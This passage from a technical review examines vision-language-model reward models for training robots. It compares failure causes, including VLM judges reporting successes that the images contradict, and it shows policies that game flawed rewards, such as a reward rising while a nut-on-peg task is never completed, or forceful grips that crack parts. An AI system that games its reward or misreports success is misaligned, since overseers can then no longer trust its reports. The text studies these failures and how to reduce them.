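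Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each scoring failure a main cause. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025, failed mainly through reward hacking, whereas SOLE-R1's failures were more often uninformative rewards.

| Main cause | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event, such as first contact or a latch opening | 34% | 14% | 17% |
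| Couldn't establish an object's state from an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported a success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The first three errors occurred with every model. The first two often involve barely visible evidence. For example, a switch can flip with hardly any change in the image, or the gripper can hide whether it has grasped an object. In the third, the model counts it as progress when the gripper is near a handle or an object is lined up with its slot. The percentages are rough because they come from only 100 attempts.

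SOLE-R1 tends to give low scores when it can't determine whether the robot has grasped an object. This makes the reward harder to exploit, but it also means that a robot that has almost learned to grasp isn't rewarded for getting close. Some robots kept hovering near an object or tapping a handle without getting a higher score.

The training data affected which problem occurred. SOLE-R1's simulated training videos included expert demonstrations with random actions inserted to create realistic mistakes and recoveries. A version trained only on expert videos, some partly reversed, led to considerably more reward hacking. Removing the written explanations mainly made the scores flatter and noisier. Training on realistic mistakes seems to help a model tell "close to the handle" from "drawer open", a distinction that reversed successes can't fully teach.

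### Fewer false positives

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) describe a case of reward hacking in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. They used Qwen3-VL to judge whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg, and trained a policy on the VLM's answers. The VLM often signaled success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut. The policy's reward kept rising during training, but the policy never completed the task.

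Their method, Demo2Reward, changes the instruction given to the VLM and leaves the model itself alone. It starts with a few demonstrations, three in the simulated tasks, and cuts each into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive frames. A person or the simulator labels whether the task is complete at the end of each clip. A second VLM looks at the first one's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which the program keeps if it increases

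$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incomplete clips that the VLM correctly rejects, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of completed clips that it accepts. The search runs for 100 steps and restarts several times.

For the task of putting a can in its place, the new instruction cut false positives from 26.1% of incomplete clips to zero, but it also cut true positives from 100% to 68.8%. The objective rose from 0.749 to 1.007, but an instruction that made the VLM reject every clip would score 1. The search restarts because it can easily get stuck on such an instruction.

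Giving up nearly a third of the true positives makes sense under the reweighting rule. If every failure scores 0 and successes average 0.688, only successes score above the mean, so only they should become more common. Missed successes slow learning, but false positives can teach the robot the wrong behaviour.

The final instructions describe the objects and list visible conditions for success. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because that description worked better with the VLM. Policies trained with these instructions did better in most simulated tests. After around 100 attempts, a physical robot's success rate at putting a lid on a pot was about 20% higher than with the original instruction, and similar to the rate from training with a hand-written success test.

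The zero false-positive rate comes from the same demonstrations used to select the instruction. In those clips, the task is incomplete only when a successful attempt has not finished yet. Opening the wrong drawer never appears in a correct demonstration, so the search does not directly favor instructions that rule it out. Gumbsch and colleagues add that an instruction could fit the demonstrations too closely and fail when the camera or lighting changes.

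### Better scores and better policies

Offline accuracy is still useful. Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots on three tasks with reward models of varying quality, most of them saved at different stages of the same training. Reward models that were more accurate on held-out recordings tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

They then trained a physical robot to put a toy monkey on a towel and to open a drawer. After training, they ran 20 trials of each policy on each task.

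| Reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward also had a lower error than the other model on recorded attempts. With 20 trials, the gap between 50% and 75% could be due to chance, but the gap between 10% and 50% probably isn't.

Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, similarly report that versions of it that ranked recordings better also trained simulated robots faster. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised success on a one-stage task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. They attribute the difference largely to RoboReward's tendency to give full reward when the robot picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake.

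These results are compatible with the drawer experiment, where Robometer also raised the success rate. Better average accuracy can improve success while one type of failure becomes more common, and a study that reports only success won't show that increase. Across the drawer runs with the simpler form of training, the change in wrong-drawer failures barely correlated with the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures (0.10). It correlated much more strongly with how far the mean score of wrong-drawer failures was above the overall mean (0.80).

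Robometer's training may explain why it did well on one task and badly on the other. Its developers paired videos with instructions for different tasks, so the model learned to reject many kinds of wrong behaviour. But opening the upper drawer instead of the middle one is the same action on a nearly identical object. *CriticHack* recommends adding such cases to the training data.

### Excess force after training

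All of these studies measure whether the robot completed its task or chose the right object. None measures how often the trained robot uses excess force or balances loads poorly, although the reweighting rule applies to these errors too.

The initial policy uses the 6-, 20- and 80-newton grips on the ceramic part in 30%, 50% and 20% of attempts. The 6-newton grip drops the part and scores 0. The other two both look successful after the lift and score 1, although the 80-newton grip cracks the part. The mean score is 0.7, so training makes both of these grips more common. With strong optimisation, the 6-newton grip disappears and the other two keep their ratio of five to two. Sound grips rise from 50% to 71% of attempts, and cracked parts rise from 20% to 29%. As with the drawers, success and damage increase together, but here even a better reading of the images could not distinguish the two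 outcomes.

*Compact Visuotactile World Models for Lifting* (Ma, 2026), one of the few studies that count excess force after training, found a similar pattern. Ma trained a simulated gripper to lift boxes without exceeding 8 newtons at either finger. The reward came from a small network that predicts what will happen next, not from a VLM. The reward rose with the box's predicted height and fell if the predicted force exceeded the limit. The table gives results for boxes like those in the training data.

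| Policy | Lifted the box | Exceeded 8 newtons | Lifted within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only, before reinforcement learning | 56.7% | 28.9% | 27.8% |
| Camera only, after | 76.7% | 75.6% | 20.0% |
| Camera and touch, before | 45.6% | 35.6% | 23.3% |
| Camera and touch, after | 83.3% | 57.8% | 27.8% |

The camera-only policy improved by 20 points when judged by lifting alone. But it exceeded the force limit far more often, and fewer of its lifts stayed within that limit.

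Poor force estimates are one likely reason the camera-only policy broke the force limit more often after training. Its network's peak-force forecasts were off by about 2.6 newtons on average, compared with 0.45 with touch. The penalty was probably also too small. Holding the box at full height earned 1 point per step, while a finger pressing at 10 newtons incurred a penalty of only ½ × (2/8)², or about 0.03. The policy with touch also broke the limit more often after training, so better sensing alone didn't solve the problem. Ma counted force over the whole attempt, including a scripted approach and lowering that the policy didn't control.

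Other studies report excess force in policies that didn't learn from a visual reward. In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025), robots learned by imitation to pull objects out of clutter. The camera-only policy failed to react to large contact forces 412 times, compared with 22 times for a policy that could also sense force. *Never Too Late for Force* (2026) describes a camera-only policy that couldn't reliably tell when a book had reached the back of its slot and sometimes kept pushing after that.

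## Combining visual judgement with physical measurement

If a camera can't show how hard a gripper presses, an engineer can measure the force with a sensor and include it in the reward alongside the VLM's judgement of what happened to the part.

### A combined reward

Let v be the VLM's score for a lift, from 0 to 1, F the largest force at either fingertip and F_max the most the part can bear. A simple combined reward is

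$$R = v - \lambda \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{F - F_{\max}}{F_{\max}}\right)$$

where the weight λ sets the price of excess force. The ceramic part tolerates 50 newtons, so an 80-newton grip exceeds the limit by 0.6 of its value and costs 0.6λ. A grip that is too weak needs no penalty, because the part visibly falls and v drops.

Suppose the part swings slightly in the 20-newton grip, so the VLM scores that lift at 0.9 and the steadier 80-newton lift at 1. The last row uses the earlier frequencies of 30%, 50% and 20%.

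| Grip | Visual score | R, λ = 0.1 | R, λ = 0.5 | R, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 N (drops the part) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 N (sound) | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 80 N (cracks the part) | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

With λ = 0.1, the visual term dominates the reward, and strong training would teach the robot to crack every part. Above about 0.17, the sound grip scores best, but weak training under the reweighting rule still makes cracks more common unless λ exceeds about 0.73. At λ = 0.5, for example, cracks become more common because the cracking grip scores 0.70, above the mean of 0.59.

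A very large weight causes a different failure, in which the robot learns not to touch the part. Suppose a robot that tries to grip the part properly still overshoots to 80 newtons one time in five. Its average reward is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.6λ). This falls below 0, the reward for leaving the part alone, once λ exceeds about 7.7.

The engineer could avoid choosing a weight by setting R to zero whenever the force exceeds the limit. But then 51 newtons scores the same as 80, and a robot that always grips too hard gets no signal to loosen its grip.

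### Rewards that use a simulator's measurements

A simulator provides positions, speeds and contact forces directly. Three recent systems use simulator data for the physical part of their reward, and each uses the visual model for a different purpose.

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GROVE*, add two scores:

$$R = \omega_V R_V + \omega_L R_L$$

For each instruction, a language model writes a program that computes R_L using constraints on quantities such as joint positions and speeds. R_V is a CLIP similarity computed without camera images during training. A small network called Pose2CLIP uses the simulated body's joint angles to predict the features that CLIP would give a realistic picture of that pose. Both terms are therefore computed from the simulator's state.

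Thirty people watched the resulting movements for five instructions, such as "conduct the orchestra", and rated them from 0 to 10.

| Reward | Task completion | Naturalness | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on simulator images | 6.11 | 5.94 | 59 min |
| Written constraints | 6.65 | 6.18 | 19 min |
| CLIP on simulator images, with constraints | 6.95 | 6.29 | 47 min |
| Pose2CLIP | 6.79 | 5.95 | 16 min |
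| Pose2CLIP, with constraints | 7.92 | 6.79 | 7 min |

The combinations did better than either part alone. On a separate bowing task, GROVE scored 6.28 after 47 minutes of training, while VLM-RM, even with improved textures, scored 3.48 after 411 minutes. These results don't show that GROVE limits force, because people rated what they could see and the constraints concern movement.

GROVE also uses the visual score to check the written program. If the average R_V falls for eight steps in a row and ends below 0.1, the language model writes a new program. Without this check, task completion was 7.27 instead of 7.92. For the ceramic part, the same check could discard a good force limit, because a robot that is learning to grip gently may drop more parts at first, which would lower its visual score.

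In *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025), Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues use a VLM to revise a reward function rather than to compute the reward. Their system, MoVLR, starts with a coded reward for a simulated human body with 700 muscles. A planner finds the movement that maximises the reward, and a VLM compares a video of that movement with the best earlier attempt and writes a critique. A language model then edits the code, and the cycle repeats up to 15 times, which takes about two hours. Every term in the final reward, such as the height of the centre of mass, comes from the simulator.

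Feedback from full videos produced longer walks and more accurate handling of objects than feedback from four still frames or text summaries. In the results, a reward designed by human experts did slightly better at walking than MoVLR, although the conclusion ranks MoVLR higher. On rough ground, the body covered 2.76 metres in 10 seconds, compared with 2.41 metres using a reward developed on flat ground. Both distances were far short of the roughly 10 metres it would have covered at the requested speed of about 1 metre per second.

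MoVLR's language model receives simulator code that includes variables such as contact forces, so it could write a force penalty into the reward. But a new reward is kept only if the VLM prefers the resulting video, and a VLM comparing videos of 20- and 80-newton grips on a rigid part has no good basis for choosing the gentler one.

In *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026), the VLM watches a video, lists the events, and writes candidate rules about their order, for instance that a cube moves towards the goal and reaches it within some time limit. The numbers in these rules come from successful runs of the simulated robot, not from the VLM. In the manipulation tasks, 70% of these runs are used to set the thresholds and time limits, and the other 30% are used to screen the rules. A rule is kept if about nine in ten of the screening runs satisfy it.

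Each rule returns a margin instead of a yes or no. If "near" means within δ of the object, the margin at distance d is δ − d. "Eventually near" returns the largest margin over a period, and "always near" returns the smallest. With δ = 5 centimetres and distances of 8, 4 and 6, the margins are −3, 1 and −1, so "eventually near" returns 1 and "always near" returns −3. The reward averages the scaled margins of the short rules and, for manipulation, adds a one-time bonus for each new stage of the task.

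All seven rules for a cube-pushing task passed the screening. For a four-legged robot, with rules drawn from a video of a dog on a treadmill, 4 of GPT-5.6's 11 candidates passed, as did 7 of Qwen's 15 and all 6 of Gemini's. Passing the screening didn't guarantee a useful reward. At commanded speeds of 1.9 metres per second or more, the policy trained with Gemini's rules never matched the requested speed, while the policies trained with GPT-5.6's and Qwen's rules always did. However, the Gemini version also used different settings, and the screening runs only covered speeds up to 1.6 metres per second.

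Across four manipulation tasks, the robot met the success condition at some point in 85.8% of attempts and still met it at the end in 67.0%. The figures were 81.5% and 59.5% with hand-written rewards, and 65.0% and 42.3% with Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward code directly. These comparisons are between whole rewards, so they don't isolate the effect of the screening.

The worst result, on standing a peg upright, shows how a measured limit can be wrong. The robot succeeded at some point in 59% of attempts, but only 5% ended in success, often because the peg fell after the robot let go. Atasever and colleagues trace this to the fitted rule, which counted the peg as upright at tilts of up to 15.9 degrees, although it tips over at 11.8 degrees. The correct limit can be calculated from the peg's dimensions, because a uniform peg tips when its centre of mass passes the edge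 of its base, at an angle whose tangent is the peg's width divided by its height.

A force limit fitted to successful runs could fail in the same way. Among the ceramic lifts that look successful, two in seven use 80 newtons. Video2STL sets some upper limits at the 95th percentile, which here would be 80 newtons, so the penalty would never apply to a grip that cracks the part.

| System | Job of the visual model | From the simulator |
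|---|---|---|
| GROVE | Scores how well a pose matches the instruction | Joint angles, positions and speeds |
| MoVLR | Compares videos and suggests changes to the reward | All the quantities in the coded reward |
| Video2STL | Lists events and their order | Object positions, body tilt, foot height and motor torque |

For the walking robot, Video2STL counts a foot as touching the ground when the foot is within a few millimetres of it. A table resting its whole weight on two diagonal feet would count as having all four in contact if the other two were that close to the floor.

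### Force and touch as inputs to reward models

The November 2026 survey by Liang and colleagues includes a table of 114 reward models that use foundation models (large pretrained models such as CLIP or a VLM). The table's key lists inputs including images, video, multiple camera views, the robot's actions and joint state, and the simulator's state, but it has no category for force or touch. The survey lists TaRL, which judges progress from maps of touch, only among methods that don't use a foundation model.

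The table doesn't rule out that such a reward has used force, because a robot's joint state can include motor torques and a simulator's state can include contact forces. But it does suggest that combining a VLM's score with a fingertip measurement is largely untested. The closest experiment, Ma's simulated lifting task, used a small prediction network instead of a VLM.

### What force input does for policies

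There is much more evidence about policies that receive force or touch data. The three systems below extend π0.5, a successor to the vision-language-action model π0, and learn by imitating demonstrations. None of them uses a reward, so their success rates show whether force information helps a robot act better, not whether it would help a reward model judge better.

| System | Tasks | Without force or touch | With it |
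|---|---|---|---|
| TaF-VLA | Average of seven | 37.1% | 64.8% |
| FACT | Average of five | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| VisForce | Inserting a cup, then pouring | 20% | 70% |
| VisForce | Moving bread with tongs | 5% | 55% |
| VisForce | Standing a peg up and inserting it | 5% | 40% |

*Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes TaF-VLA, whose touch sensors use a small camera to film a soft pad as it deforms. Before learning any task, the touch encoder learns to match these images with readings from force sensors. The benefit varied by task, with success rising from 53.3% to 66.7% for inserting a tube and from zero to 33.3% for picking up weights with tweezers. Each task had 15 trials, so the individual figures are rough.

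*Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) presents FACT, which separates the effect of force input from the effect of better training. The original π0.5 succeeded in 39.0% of attempts. Training with more practice at small corrections raised this to 56.0% without force input, and adding force input raised it to 66.0%, so most of the improvement came from training. With the original model, the robot also erased a whiteboard in all 40 attempts, because the robot's controller yields on contact and keeps the pressure steady by itself.

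Parés-Morlans and colleagues also trained a version with random noise in place of the force readings. Success fell from 60% to 5% at inserting a key and from 75% to 17.5% at pushing a button. The policy without any force input reached 37.5% with the key and 57.5% with the button, so the noise evidently hurt performance, and these drops exaggerate the value of the force readings.

*VisForce* (Lee and Lim, 2026) draws the force on each finger as an arrow in the camera image, and the desired forces in a picture of the goal. Its egg test is a real counterpart to the three ceramic grips. The egg should slip at 0.12 newtons per finger and break at 1.0, while 0.4 is about right. With 0.4 as the target, the robot lifted the egg safely in 70% of trials when the forces were drawn in the images, and in 35% when it received the same information as numbers.

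On the three longer tasks, providing force readings as plain numbers gave the same final success rates as providing no force information. Drawing the arrows gave only 5% to 15% success without a component that links the current image to the goal picture. If reward models behave similarly, adding a force reading to a VLM's prompt may achieve little. Subtracting a force penalty outside the VLM avoids this problem, because the force then affects the reward whether or not the VLM uses it.

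### What measurement costs

Wrist force sensors are expensive and fragile, according to Huang and colleagues. Measuring grip force requires fingertip sensors, which wear and have to be calibrated. If a sensor reads 10% low, a 55-newton grip registers as 49.5 and passes a 50-newton limit. The engineer would have to lower the limit to 45 newtons to allow for that error.

Calibration also transfers poorly between sensors. Huang and colleagues compared their force-matched touch features with a network that converts touch images into force values. When they switched to a similar custom-built sensor that neither had trained on, average success on four tasks fell from 75.0% to 60.3% with the features and from 66.7% to 30.0% with the predicted forces. This complicates a combined reward, because checking a limit in newtons requires force values rather than features.

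A simulator can provide force readings without physical sensors, but they are only as accurate as its model of contact. Many simulators treat contact as a stiff spring. If a finger presses 0.1 millimetres into a part, a stiffness of 200 newtons per millimetre gives a force of 20 newtons, while a stiffness of 800 gives 80. An error in the stiffness setting could therefore make a grip that would crack the part appear safe.

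Someone also has to decide how much force is too much. Lee and Lim set the desired force of each finger separately for every object and every stage of a task. A factory that handles one ceramic part can break a few to find the limit, then use that limit for years. A household robot handles thousands of objects, and using a VLM to estimate their strength would bring back some of the uncertainty that the sensor was meant to remove.

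### Whether better video models could replace sensors

Some evidence supports the view that measurement is a temporary fix and that better video models will eventually estimate force from images alone. Training a video encoder on measured forces made its estimates more accurate, and FACT's change in training improved results where a force sensor might otherwise have seemed necessary. For handling chocolate, where a gentle grip is enough, camera-only π0.5 already succeeded in 73.3% of trials, compared with 93.3% with touch. Soft fingers, bending materials and a well-placed camera all give a better model more visual information about force.

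The opposing view is that some quantities have to be measured physically. Huang and colleagues argue that colour images don't contain the information needed to lift weights with tweezers, because the first small slips can't be seen before the weight falls. All three of their camera-only policies failed every trial. These failures don't prove that images are insufficient, because a better policy might learn to squeeze harder whenever it recognises a metal weight.

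The stronger argument, from mechanics, is that video of the rigid grips and the closed crate doesn't contain the missing information, so a better video model can only learn which case is more common.

The optimistic view also depends on sensors, since a model that judges force by eye needs measured forces to learn from. But a reward is needed only during training, so an engineer could fit fingertip sensors to one laboratory robot, train a policy there with the combined reward and copy it to cheaper robots without sensors. That would work if all the grippers apply the same force for the same command and the parts are equally strong. If either varies in a way the camera can't show, the cheaper robots need sensors too.
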